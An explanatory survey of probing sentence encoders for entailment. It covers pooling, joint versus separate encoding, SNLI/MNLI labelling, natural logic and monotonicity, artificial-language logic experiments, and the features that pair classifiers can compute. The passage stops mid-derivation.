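# Probing Sentence Encoders for Inference Relations, and the Limits of Interpreting Sentence Vectors

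## Sentence vectors, entailment and probes

A sentence encoder is a neural network that maps a sentence of any length to a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Search engines and clustering tools use these vectors because a computer can compare two of them quickly. Researchers in computational linguistics want to know how much of a sentence's meaning the vectors preserve, and they can test this with inference. Anyone who understands "Every dog barked" can tell that it implies that every poodle barked, but not that every animal did. If the vectors preserve meaning, it should be possible to work out such relations from the two sentences' vectors alone. Researchers usually check this by training a small classifier, or probe, on the vectors and counting how often it gets the relation right.

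### From words to one vector

Most encoders start from word vectors. One version of GloVe, a widely used set, gives each English word fifty numbers, and the entry for "government" begins 0.388, −1.083, 0.450. Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, in *Semantics and Deep Learning* (2024), explain that an algorithm estimates these numbers from how words are used in texts, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Individual numbers do not correspond neatly to features a person could name, such as gender or part of speech.

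The simplest encoder adds or averages the vectors of the words in the sentence. This discards word order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" get the same vector. The resulting vector also doesn't show which part of a sentence a "not" applies to.

A recurrent network processes the words one at a time. At step *k*, it combines the current word's vector with the memory vector from step *k* − 1 to produce a new memory vector. The encoder can use the last memory vector as the sentence vector, or average the memory vectors from all the steps. Because each memory vector depends on the ones before it, word order affects the sentence vector.

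Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, use self-attention, which lets each word's vector include information from every other word in the input. They output one vector per word or piece of a word, and pooling then reduces these to a single vector for the sentence. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three pooling methods in *Sentence-BERT*: keeping only the vector of a special marker at the start of the input, averaging all the vectors, and taking the largest value in each dimension across the vectors.

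The choice turns out to matter a good deal. Reimers and Gurevych measured how well the closeness of two sentence vectors tracked human ratings of similarity, on a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation. With BERT, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, averaging scored 54.81 over seven datasets and the start marker only 29.19. A plain average of GloVe vectors, with no sentence-level network at all, scored 61.32. After further training on inference pairs, the same size of BERT reached 74.89. So "the BERT vector of a sentence" is not a well-defined thing until one says how it was pooled and what the network's training was. (A low score here does not show that the information is missing, either. It shows that plain closeness does not bring it out, and a trained classifier might.)

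### Encoding two sentences together

BERT was instead designed to encode sentence pairs jointly. The premise (the sentence one reasons from) and the hypothesis (the sentence being judged) go into the network together, separated by a marker, and attention runs across both from the first layer on. Joint encoding produces no independent vector for either sentence.

The difference is easy to write down. With a sentence encoder *E* and a classifier *g*, the procedure is

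*u* = *E*(premise), *v* = *E*(hypothesis), label = *g*(*u*, *v*).

With joint encoding it is

label = *g*(*E*(premise, hypothesis)).

In the first case, *u* does not depend on the hypothesis, so the encoder has to include in it any information about the premise that a hypothesis might require. In the second case, the network can look up just the information in the premise that the given hypothesis requires, and its internal vector for a word in the premise may already reflect a comparison with the hypothesis.

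Engineers mostly care about the choice between joint encoding and sentence vectors because of computing time. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, a joint encoder must run on every pair, which is 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. Sentence vectors cut that to about five seconds. Reimers and Gurevych also compared the two methods, both with the smaller BERT, on a set of arguments from online debates. The scores were almost the same when training and test data shared their topics (74.84 for joint encoding, 74.13 for sentence vectors). On topics absent from training, joint encoding scored 57.23 and sentence vectors 50.65. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to word-by-word comparison of the two sentences, which only joint encoding allows.

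A joint encoder processes the premise and hypothesis together, so finding an inference relation in its internal vectors does not show that a vector computed from the premise alone contains that relation.

### Entailment, and the labels people give

A premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis is true in every possible case where the premise is true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this semantic entailment and separates it from formal entailment, in which every word except the logical ones may take on any meaning. Under the semantic definition, "raspberry" and "fruit" keep their ordinary meanings, so "She ate a raspberry" entails "She ate some fruit". Two sentences contradict each other when no possible case makes both true. If the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis, the pair is neutral. Swapping the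 premise and hypothesis can change whether entailment holds, but not whether the sentences contradict each other.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of giving a pair one of these three labels, but it defines them more loosely. For the early competitions, Ido Dagan and colleagues counted a pair as entailment if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. In an example from Abzianidze and colleagues, the speaker says they were in Shapiro's office in Century City, and the annotators accepted that Shapiro works in Century City, although Shapiro might keep an office there and work somewhere else. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) makes a related distinction between explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar, and implied ones, which also need world knowledge, conversational convention or some other extra step. Most NLI datasets contain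 far more explicit entailments than implied ones.

Much of this research uses two datasets. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs whose premises are almost all photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the multi-genre corpus, MNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of written and spoken English.

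Paid workers wrote the hypotheses for both datasets, following instructions. For SNLI, each worker saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Paired with the original caption, these became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples.

Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences in each SNLI pair to the scene in a single photo so that each pair would have one right answer. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they are about the same sinking; otherwise both may well be true. Assuming a single scene settles such cases, but it also creates some odd contradictions. In SNLI, a dog running through a marsh with a leash in its mouth is labeled as contradicting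 a ship hitting an iceberg. The two are logically compatible, but one photo would hardly show both.

People also disagree about the labels. Four more workers labelled each pair in a tenth of SNLI, and the majority among the five labels became the official, or "gold", label. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and Williams and colleagues found 58.2% agreement for MNLI. Neutral pairs cause the most disagreement. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues collected five new judgements on each of 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral. The majority chose entailment for 31 pairs, and the annotators were unanimous on only 105. The researchers had picked the pairs to study what happens when the photo replaces the caption, so the proportions may not hold for neutral pairs in general. Still, annotators who split three to two rated their confidence in their own answers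 at 4.67 out of 6 on average, which suggests they were not guessing.

A classifier that scores well on SNLI reproduces majority judgements about imagined photographs. These judgements largely, but not entirely, match strict entailment, and some of the classifier's answers that are scored as errors may be defensible readings.

### Natural logic

A cleaner test requires sentence pairs whose labels follow from a rule, and natural logic provides them. It derives inferences from changes to the words of ordinary sentences, without first translating the sentences into a formal language. The tradition goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. Work on neural networks most often uses the version in MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* (2009).

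MacCartney and Manning begin with two sets *x* and *y* in a universe *U*. Some things may be in both sets, some only in *x*, some only in *y* and some in neither. Each of these four regions is either empty or not, which makes sixteen combinations. In nine of them, *x* or *y* is empty or contains everything in *U*. They drop these nine, leaving seven relations, because words that apply to nothing or to everything are of little use in ordinary speech.

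| Relation | Example | Definition | Relation after adding "not" to both | NLI label, if it holds from premise to hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | *x* = *y* | Equivalence | Entailment |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | *x* ⊂ *y* | Reverse entailment | Entailment |
| Reverse entailment | European, French | *x* ⊃ *y* | Forward entailment | Neutral |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | no overlap; together they make up *U* | Negation | Contradiction |
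| Alternation | cat, dog | no overlap; something lies outside both | Cover | Contradiction |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | overlap; together they make up *U* | Alternation | Neutral |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | all other cases | Independence | Neutral |

Cover is the least familiar. Everything is an animal or a nonhuman, since humans are animals, and a crow is both.

The same definitions work for whole sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Forward entailment is then entailment in the strict sense: the first sentence's set of worlds lies inside the second's. The last column of the table follows from this.

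What remains is to get from a relation between words to a relation between the sentences that contain them. This depends on the context, meaning the rest of the sentence. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, treat a context as a function *f* that takes a concept and returns a sentence, so that *f*(X) is the sentence with X in the gap. Write X ⊑ Y when everything that falls under X also falls under Y, and ⇒ for entailment. Then:

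- *f* is upward monotone if, for all X and Y, X ⊑ Y implies *f*(X) ⇒ *f*(Y);
- *f* is downward monotone if, for all X and Y, X ⊑ Y implies *f*(Y) ⇒ *f*(X).

The gap in "Some … are playing" is upward monotone, because if some cats are playing, some animals are. The gap in "All … are playing" is downward monotone, because if all animals are playing, all cats are. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses both examples. Monotonicity is a property of a position, so it can vary within a sentence. The gap in "All cats are …" is upward monotone, because if all cats are running, all cats are moving. Some positions are neither, such as the gap in "Most … talk", since "most humans talk" does not entail "most animals talk" or vice versa.

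Monotonicity covers only containment, so MacCartney and Manning generalise it to all seven relations. Each context gets a projectivity signature, a function *P* from relations to relations. If two words that stand in relation *R* fill the same gap in the context, the resulting expressions stand in relation *P*(*R*). The fourth column of the table is the signature of "not". Other contexts lose information. For example, "cat" and "dog" exclude each other, but "eats cats" and "eats dogs" are independent, since an animal can eat both.

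When contexts nest, their signatures apply from the inside out. MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, use the example "Nobody can enter without a shirt". Shirts are clothes, so "shirt" forward-entails "clothes". "Without" reverses the entailment and "nobody" reverses it again, so the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

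If premise and hypothesis differ in several places, the method makes one edit at a time and joins the resulting relations. To get from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle", it first replaces "cat" with "dog", which gives alternation. It then inserts "not", which gives negation. Alternation followed by negation makes forward entailment, because if no cat is a dog, every cat is a non-dog. Finally, it replaces "dog" with "poodle". This is reverse entailment between the words, but "not" changes it to forward entailment. Two forward entailments join to make another, so the premise entails the hypothesis.

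The method has limits. Of the 49 ways to join two relations, 17 leave more than one relation possible, and long chains of edits tend to end with no information. The method also misses some simple logic. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) points out that it would call "some dog eats" and "every dog does not eat" independent, when one is true exactly if the other is false, and adds rules to fix this. MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, correctly answered 43 of 44 quantifier problems in a test suite written by linguists, but only 59% of problems with longer, more natural passages and two possible answers. Most everyday inference also requires more than natural logic. Its narrowness is useful for testing vectors, though, because within its scope natural logic determines the label, so annotators don't have to vote on it.

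### One inference in full

In an example from Rozanova and colleagues, the premise is "I did not eat any fruit for breakfast" and the hypothesis is "I did not eat any raspberries for breakfast".

1. The sentences differ by one edit, "fruit" to "raspberries".
2. All raspberries are fruit and some fruit are not raspberries, so the relation from "fruit" to "raspberries" is reverse entailment.
3. The context is "I did not eat any … for breakfast". Eating is upward monotone here and leaves the relation alone. "Not" is downward monotone and turns reverse entailment into forward entailment.
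4. Forward entailment from premise to hypothesis means the label is entailment.

Checking possible worlds gives the same result, because every world in which the speaker ate no fruit is a world in which the speaker ate no raspberries.

Without the negation, the premise is "I ate some fruit for breakfast" and the hypothesis is "I ate some raspberries for breakfast". Steps 1 and 2 are as before, but nothing in the context reverses the relation, so it stays reverse entailment. The label is neutral, since the fruit may have been a banana. Swapping premise and hypothesis flips the labels in both examples. "I ate some raspberries" entails "I ate some fruit", while "I did not eat any raspberries" leaves open whether the speaker ate fruit.

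These four pairs show why monotonicity is a popular test. A classifier that detects only which of the two words is more general will get half of the four right, which is no better than chance. The same is true of a classifier that detects only the negation. The label depends on the combination of the two facts, so a classifier that only adds up a weight for each fact cannot compute it. Either the classifier must be able to combine them, or the encoder must have already done some of the combining. A high score does not make clear which of these happened.

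### What a probe is

To probe a sentence encoder, researchers choose a property, such as the tense of the main verb, and collect sentences labeled with the correct answer. They run these sentences through the encoder and store the resulting vectors. The encoder is then kept frozen, meaning that it no longer changes, while they train a classifier to predict the property from the vectors. The classifier is often a simple one, such as logistic regression, and they test it on sentences not used in training.

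*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general form of a probing experiment. A model *f*, trained on some original task, turns an input *x* into an internal vector *f*ₗ(*x*) at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps that vector to a property *z*, and the experimenter reports a score such as accuracy. The score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, and many of the later objections are based on this.

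Researchers used to judge sentence vectors by how well they worked in practical tasks, but those tasks require so many abilities at once that success does not reveal what the vectors contain. Probing caught on because it was more informative. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) put together ten probing tasks on simple linguistic features and ran them on three kinds of encoder, trained in eight ways.

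People usually infer that if the probe succeeds, the information is in the vector, and if it fails, the information is absent or at least not in a usable form. Belinkov notes that researchers variously describe success as showing the quality of a representation, the readability of its information or its extractability, often without defining these terms. These are different claims. For example, a vector may contain enough information to determine a sentence's tense in principle, even though no simple classifier can extract it.

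Unlike tense, which is a property of one sentence, an inference relation such as entailment holds between two. A probe for it must therefore be a pair classifier, which takes two sentence vectors and usually some measure of how they differ. In a recent example, *Focus On Facts* (2026) trains classifiers on the frozen vectors of 9,842 SNLI pairs and tests them on 9,824 others. The encoder computes each vector in a pair without access to the other sentence, so neither vector contains the label, and the relation first appears when the classifier combines them.

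If a pair classifier succeeds, the two vectors together contain enough information for that classifier, with that training, to predict those labels. The classifier may be using the content of the sentences or some regularity in how people wrote them, and a classifier trained for another task might use quite different parts of the same vectors. If the pair classifier fails, the vectors may lack the information, the classifier may be too simple to extract it, or the labels may be unreliable. Neither result settles whether a sentence vector has an interpretation of its own, which a good probe would uncover, or has one only relative to the task someone uses to read it.

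## Networks trained on artificial languages with logical labels

Exact labels are easiest to get in an artificial language. The researcher fixes a small vocabulary and grammar, states how the words relate (all dogs are animals, say), and has a program work out the correct label for any two sentences. A network then trains on some of the pairs and is tested on the rest. When Bowman (2013) wrote *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, he knew of no earlier attempt to build an inference system on learned vectors. The sentences had the form "some dog bark", without tense or agreement, and the labels were the seven relations of natural logic. *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014) extended the design to harder cases.

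### The tree-structured network

The network follows the brackets in the sentence. For "((all dogs) bark)", it combines the vectors for "all" and "dogs" into one vector of the same length, *n*, and then combines that with the vector for "bark". It uses the same function each time. If *l* and *r* are the vectors of the left and right parts, the plain version computes

*y* = tanh(*M*[*l*; *r*] + *b*).

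Here [*l*; *r*] is the two vectors placed end to end, *M* is an *n* × 2*n* matrix of learned weights, *b* is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Inside the brackets, a number in *l* adds the same amount whatever *r* is. The tensor version adds a term that multiplies the two parts together. Its *i*th output is

*y*ᵢ = tanh(*M*[*l*; *r*] + *b*)ᵢ + tanh(Σⱼ Σₖ *l*ⱼ *T*ᵢⱼₖ *r*ₖ).

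The same number in *l* can now push the output up for one *r* and down for another. The price is *n*³ extra weights in the tensor *T*. (Bowman's 2013 network put both terms inside a single tanh.)

The network builds a vector *u* for the first sentence and, separately, a vector *v* for the second. A comparison layer then takes both. It has the same form as the function above, with weights of its own and with max(*x*, 0) + 0.01 min(*x*, 0) in place of tanh, and it outputs 75 numbers. A final layer turns these into one score *z* for each of the seven relations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

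P(relation *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Training adjusts every weight, including the word vectors, to make the correct relation more probable.

The whole network is trained on the inference labels, with nothing frozen, so this is not a probing experiment. If the network succeeds, vectors of this length can hold the information the inferences require, and training on the labels can find such vectors. The design can't show whether an encoder trained on ordinary text would learn similar ones. The encoder and the comparison layer also learn together, so the sentence vectors only have to work with that layer. Bowman and colleagues admitted that inspecting the weights gave little insight into how their networks encoded the logic.

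### Joining two relations

The table gives the relation of *a* to *c* that follows from the relation of *a* to *b* (rows) and that of *b* to *c* (columns). A dash means that more than one relation is possible.

| | Equiv. | Forward | Reverse | Negation | Altern. | Cover | Indep. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Equiv. | Forward | Reverse | Negation | Altern. | Cover | Indep. |
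| **Forward entailment** | Forward | Forward | – | Altern. | Altern. | – | – |
| **Reverse entailment** | Reverse | – | Reverse | Cover | – | Cover | – |
| **Negation** | Negation | Cover | Altern. | Equiv. | Reverse | Forward | Indep. |
| **Alternation** | Altern. | – | Altern. | Forward | – | Forward | – |
| **Cover** | Cover | Cover | – | Reverse | Reverse | – | – |
| **Independence** | Indep. | – | – | Indep. | – | – | – |

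Forward entailment followed by negation gives alternation, the relation between two sets that don't overlap and don't together cover everything. For example, let *a* be the turtles, *b* the reptiles and *c* everything that is not a reptile. All turtles are reptiles, so no turtle is in *c*. But some reptiles, such as snakes, are in neither *a* nor *c*.

To test whether a network can learn these rules, Bowman and colleagues made up 80 names for sets drawn from a domain of seven elements. They trained on half of the 6,400 ordered pairs of names. They tested on the other half, leaving out the 240 pairs whose relation does not follow from the training pairs, since even a perfect reasoner would have to guess those. Each name started with a random vector, so the network could learn about a name only through its relations to other names.

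Always answering "independence" would have scored 53.8%. The plain comparison layer scored 94.0% and the tensor version 99.6%. In one test case, the training data included a cover relation between *p*₆ and *p*₂₈ and a negation relation between *p*₂₈ and *p*₂₄. By the table, together these imply that *p*₆ reverse-entails *p*₂₄. The tensor network got this right, while the plain one answered "independence".

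Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*, ran the experiment with slightly different settings and got 98.1% for the tensor network and 84.8% for the plain one. The tensor network was also right on 87.7% of the pairs that do not follow from the training data. It must have reached those answers by some means other than deduction, perhaps by treating names with similar relations alike, so a correct answer on a provable pair is weaker evidence of deduction than it seems.

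### Nested formulas

The next test used formulas of propositional logic, built from six variables with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "not (not *p*₁ and not *p*₂)" is equivalent to "*p*₁ or *p*₂". Six variables can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the meaning of a formula is the set of combinations that make it true. There are 2⁶⁴ such sets, which is a lot to distinguish with one short vector. A program found each label by checking the combinations.

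Bowman and colleagues trained networks on pairs of formulas with at most four operators and tested them on pairs with up to twelve. On unseen formulas within the training range, the plain tree network scored above 98% and the tensor version above 99%. A baseline that adds up the word vectors scored only 66.6% even on its training data. Past four operators, both tree networks got gradually worse, and the tensor version declined faster. The gradual decline suggests that the networks had learned a general but imprecise rule, since a network that had memorised particular formula shapes should fail abruptly at five operators.

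The tree networks, though, are given the structure of each formula. In *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015) compared them with an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what stays in its memory. The LSTM read the brackets as ordinary symbols. When it was trained on formulas with up to four operators, its accuracy fell by 10 points between four operators and five, while no tree network lost more than 4.4. When it was trained on formulas with up to six operators, with more data, it lost only 3 points between six and seven. A network can learn to use nested structure that isn't built in, but it needs more examples.

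Transformers had more trouble. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, encoded the two formulas separately and found that a transformer matched an LSTM when the training data covered all lengths. When the training formulas had at most six operators, the LSTM did better on longer ones. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (2022) reported about 51% for a transformer, roughly the score for always giving the most common label. But *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) reported 91% at seven operators with a fairly standard transformer, so the earlier result was a failure of training, not a limit of the architecture. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) describes a variant that reuses its layers and generalises further, and *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural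 Nets* (2024) reports a recursive network that works out its own tree and does better still. The table shows accuracy in per cent by number of operators, after training on at most six.

| Network | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (*Syntactic Inductive Biases*) | 51 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 48 |
| LSTM (*Syntactic Inductive Biases*) | 88 | 84 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 69 |
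| Transformer (*Investigating Recurrent Transformers*) | 91 | 81 | 73 | 65 | 58 | 54 |
| *Sparse Universal Transformer* | 98 | 97 | 94 | 90 | 88 | 81 |
| Recursive network (*On the Design Space*) | 98 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

Some of these transformers, including the sparse one, process both formulas together, so their scores are not evidence about sentence vectors. All of them are small networks trained from scratch on this one task, so their results don't show what today's large models can do with logic.

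### Quantifiers

For quantifiers, Bowman and colleagues used sentences such as "(most turtle) swim", with ten quantifiers, five nouns, four verbs and an optional "not" before the noun or verb. No test sentence appeared in training. The tensor network scored 99.7% and the plain tree network 99.2%, but a model that just added up the word vectors scored 93.9%. The sentence pattern is so rigid that word order matters only for the position of "not", so these scores are weak evidence about how well the networks handle structure.

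Bowman's 2013 study had used harder tests. It sorted 12,000 pairs into about 200 small sets, each with a single pattern of reasoning. When Bowman trained the network on 85% of every set, it labeled every pair in the remaining 15% correctly. Bowman then withheld whole patterns. The network still scored 93.6% on "most *x* bark" against "no *x* bark" when its training data had no pairs that combined "most" and "no".

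The network scored 0% on "some *x* bark" against "no *x* bark", no matter how much Bowman withheld from training. The correct label is negation, since exactly one of the two sentences is true. The network nearly always answered alternation, which also rules out both being true but doesn't require that one of them is. Bowman suggests that without any training pairs that combine "some" and "no", the data support nothing stronger than alternation. That may explain the result in the hardest setting, but not in the easiest, where the training data still contained the same pattern with "mobile" or "European" in place of "bark". Overall accuracy in the easiest setting was 97.7%, so the average didn't reveal that the network was getting one pattern wrong every time.

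### First-order logic

*Recognizing Logical Entailment* (Mul, 2018) reproduced the 2014 quantifier results to within about a point and listed nine problems with the set-up. Several made the task too easy. Sentences had at most five words, "not all" counted as a single word, and the training data contained over 4% of all possible pairs. The labels were a more serious concern, because the natural logic behind them cannot establish De Morgan's laws, which relate "and" to "or" under negation, and the program that applied it seemed to make mistakes.

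When Mul relabelled one of the training sets using first-order logic, 45.3% of the labels changed. Mul had to remove pairs with "most", because first-order logic cannot express it. All the conflicts that Mul checked by hand were errors in the old labels, yet the networks had learned the old labels almost perfectly. A score of 99% shows that a network has learned to imitate the labelling program, and whether that counts as learning logic depends on the program.

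Mul's replacement language has two quantifiers ("all" and "some"), five nouns, four transitive verbs and "not". A typical sentence is "all Europeans like some Italians". The grammar allows about 41 million pairs, of which the training set contains some 30,000, or 0.07%. To label a pair, a program translates both sentences into first-order logic and adds facts about the words, such as that all Romans are Italians. It then settles up to four questions:

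- Does the first sentence entail the second?
- Does the second entail the first?
- Do they contradict each other?
- Must at least one of them be true?

The theorem prover Prover9 looks for a proof, and if it runs out of time, the program Mace4 looks for a counterexample. A pair of sentences is labelled equivalent, for example, if the answer to both entailment questions is yes, and independent if the answer to all four questions is no.

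On this task, adding up the word vectors scored 51.3%, the plain tree network 81.7% and the tensor version 94.1%. The baseline's accuracy fell sharply because it ignores word order, and the same nouns and quantifiers can now appear in either the subject or the object. Mul and Zuidema (2019), in *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, used no trees, and their GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, scored 96.0%.

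The GRU generalised unevenly. After training on sentences of five, seven and eight words, it scored 90.4% on sentences of six and nine words, but after training on sentences of five to seven words, it did badly on those of eight and nine. Mul and Zuidema also gave it fixed GloVe vectors and swapped in words absent from its training data. Replacing "love" with "adore" lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 92.5%, but replacing "hate" with "detest" lowered it from 97.4% to 48.2%, although the vectors are about as close in one pair as in the other.

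### Familiar words among unfamiliar ones

*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) defines systematicity as a word making the same contribution to meaning whatever words surround it. For example, a speaker who understands "all" understands it in front of any noun. The paper uses artificial sentences that follow a template, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run". Their vocabulary is divided into blocks of six nouns and six verbs, each ordered from specific to general, and words from different blocks never appear in the same sentence pair. Quantifiers, modifiers and negation appear with every block, so 20 or 185 training blocks give the network ample evidence of what they mean.

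For the test, Goodwin and colleagues added 20 blocks of new nouns and verbs with random vectors. A reader can tell that "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug" without knowing what a blicket is. They tested four encoders, each of which encoded the two sentences separately. All four scored between 93% and 96% on new combinations of known words.

One of their measures takes a pair of sentences with new words that the network has classified correctly, changes a single familiar word so that the correct label also changes, and checks whether the network classifies the new pair correctly. In one case, an encoder was right every time when a modifier was deleted from the premise, but only 86.6% of the time when it was deleted from the hypothesis. Another measure swaps premise and hypothesis. The negation relation holds in either order, yet when encoders trained on 20 blocks had classified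 a negation pair correctly in one order, they classified it correctly in the other only 57% to 67% of the time.

Goodwin and colleagues reason that if the network classified the original pair correctly, it must have given the new words suitable meanings. But a random vector carries no information about whether blickets are a kind of wocket, so the network may have classified the pair correctly by chance.

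Their remaining measure avoids this problem by using the same new noun and verb in both sentences, so the label depends only on the familiar words. On this measure, accuracy on negation ranged from 24% to 91% across the four encoders after training on 20 blocks, and from 74% to 86% after training on 185. It also varied widely between blocks of new words, though the blocks have identical structure. The networks averaged about 95% on the ordinary test but had not learned one fixed meaning for each familiar word.

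Negation is also the relation that Bowman's network failed on in 2013. It is rare in data of this kind. It made up about 1% of the labels in the 2014 training set that Mul examined, and Goodwin and colleagues did not balance the relations in their training set. Too few examples may explain part of the weakness, but not why accuracy depends on which nonsense words fill the gaps.

Transformers may also score well without learning the logical rules. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested whether they could tell if sets of English sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "not" are logically consistent. Their scores were impressive, but closer analysis suggested that they had fitted the settings of the program that generated the data instead of learning the logic.

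## Classifiers trained on pairs of frozen sentence vectors

In the artificial-language experiments, the encoder and the comparison layer learned together from the inference labels. With a frozen encoder, only the classifier learns from those labels, so researchers can test whether an encoder trained for another task, such as translation, produces vectors that a classifier can use to predict entailment.

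The studies below date from 2015 to 2019 and use encoders much smaller than current embedding models, so the scores don't indicate how much information today's sentence vectors contain. But researchers still use the method (*Focus On Facts* applied it to SNLI in 2026), and the mathematics is the same for any encoder.

### The procedure

1. The encoder turns the premise into a vector *u* and, separately, the hypothesis into a vector *v*. Each has *n* numbers.
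2. The researcher builds the classifier's input, *m* = [*u*; *v*; |*u* − *v*|; *u* ∘ *v*]. Here |*u* − *v*| is the absolute difference in each coordinate and *u* ∘ *v* is the product in each coordinate, so *m* has 4*n* numbers.
3. The classifier trains on labelled pairs. Logistic regression computes one score per label, *z* = *Wm* + *b*, and applies softmax. Only *W* and *b* change.
4. The researcher counts how many labels the classifier gets right on pairs that were not in its training data.

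*SentEval* (2018), a toolkit by Alexis Conneau and Douwe Kiela, made this a standard test with mostly fixed settings. Its classifier is either logistic regression or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer between input and output.

Even logistic regression has many weights here. InferSent, the best-known encoder of the period, produces vectors of 4,096 numbers, so *m* has 16,384 entries and *W* has 49,152 weights for three labels. SICK, a popular test set for this purpose, has only about 10,000 pairs. A classifier with more weights than examples can often fit its training pairs perfectly without learning anything general, so only its score on new pairs is meaningful.

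*Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* (Mou, Men and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of adding differences and products. It used the signed difference *u* − *v*, which later work replaced with the absolute difference.

### What each feature lets a classifier compute

Suppose that logistic regression gets only [*u*; *v*]. Each label's score is then a weighted sum of the coordinates, and so is the entailment score minus the neutral score:

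*s*(*u*, *v*) = *a*·*u* + *b*·*v* + *c*.

The premise contributes one amount and the hypothesis another, and neither amount depends on the other sentence.

Now take sentences on two topics, and let a pair count as entailment exactly when the topics match and as neutral otherwise. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for premises on the two topics, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for hypotheses. A correct classifier needs

- *s*(*u*₁, *v*₁) > 0 and *s*(*u*₂, *v*₂) > 0, for the matching pairs;
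- *s*(*u*₁, *v*₂) < 0 and *s*(*u*₂, *v*₁) < 0, for the others.

Adding the two scores in the first line gives *a*·*u*₁ + *a*·*u*₂ + *b*·*v*₁ + *b*·*v*₂ + 2*c*, which must be positive. Adding the two scores in the second line gives the same expression, which must be negative. So no weights work, however good the encoder is and however long its vectors are.

An additive score could still classify all four pairs about fruit and raspberries from the first section correctly if one coordinate measured how much a sentence rules out. "I ate some raspberries" rules out more possibilities than "I ate some fruit", while "I did not eat any fruit" rules out more than "I did not eat any raspberries". The classifier could subtract the hypothesis's value from the premise's and answer "entailment" when the result is positive. This would work because the encoder would already have combined the noun with the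 negation. But the same rule would predict that "I ate some raspberries" entails any weaker sentence, including one about the weather, because an additive score can't check that two sentences are about the same thing.

Adding the signed difference *u* − *v* to [*u*; *v*] doesn't let a classifier compute anything new. As Mou and colleagues point out, applying weights *W*₀ to *u* − *v* gives *W*₀*u* − *W*₀*v*, which the classifier can already get from [*u*; *v*] by applying *W*₀ to *u* and −*W*₀ to *v*.

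The absolute difference and the product of *u* and *v* help because a weighted sum of the two vectors cannot reproduce them. If sentences on one topic have the vector (1, 0) and those on the other have (0, 1), the coordinates of *u* ∘ *v* add up to 1 when the topics match and to 0 when they differ. A threshold of one half then separates the two cases.

Both features, however, are symmetric, because |*u* − *v*| = |*v* − *u*| and *u* ∘ *v* = *v* ∘ *u*. A classifier given only these features must assign the same label when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. This suits contradiction, which is symmetric, but not entailment. "A poodle barked" entails "A dog barked" but not the reverse, so such a classifier labels at most one of the two orders correctly.

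Direction becomes readable when the classifier has a symmetric feature and the separate vectors together. Let three coordinates mark whether a sentence mentions a dog, the colour brown and running. The premise "A brown dog is running" is *u* = (1, 1, 1), and the hypothesis "A dog is running" is *v* = (1, 0, 1). Then

Σ*v*ᵢ − Σ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ = 2 − 2 = 0.

Swapping the sentences gives *u* = (1, 0, 1) and *v* = (1, 1, 1), and the sum of *v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over the coordinates is 3 − 2 = 1. Each term equals *v*ᵢ(1 − *u*ᵢ), which is 1 only where the hypothesis has a feature that the premise lacks, so the sum counts these features. Logistic regression can compute it with a weight of 1 on every coordinate of *v* and −1 on every coordinate of *u* ∘ *v*.

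Real vectors contain graded values, not zeros and ones. For these, the absolute difference does the same job, since

½(|*u*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ| + *v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ) = max(*v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ, 0).

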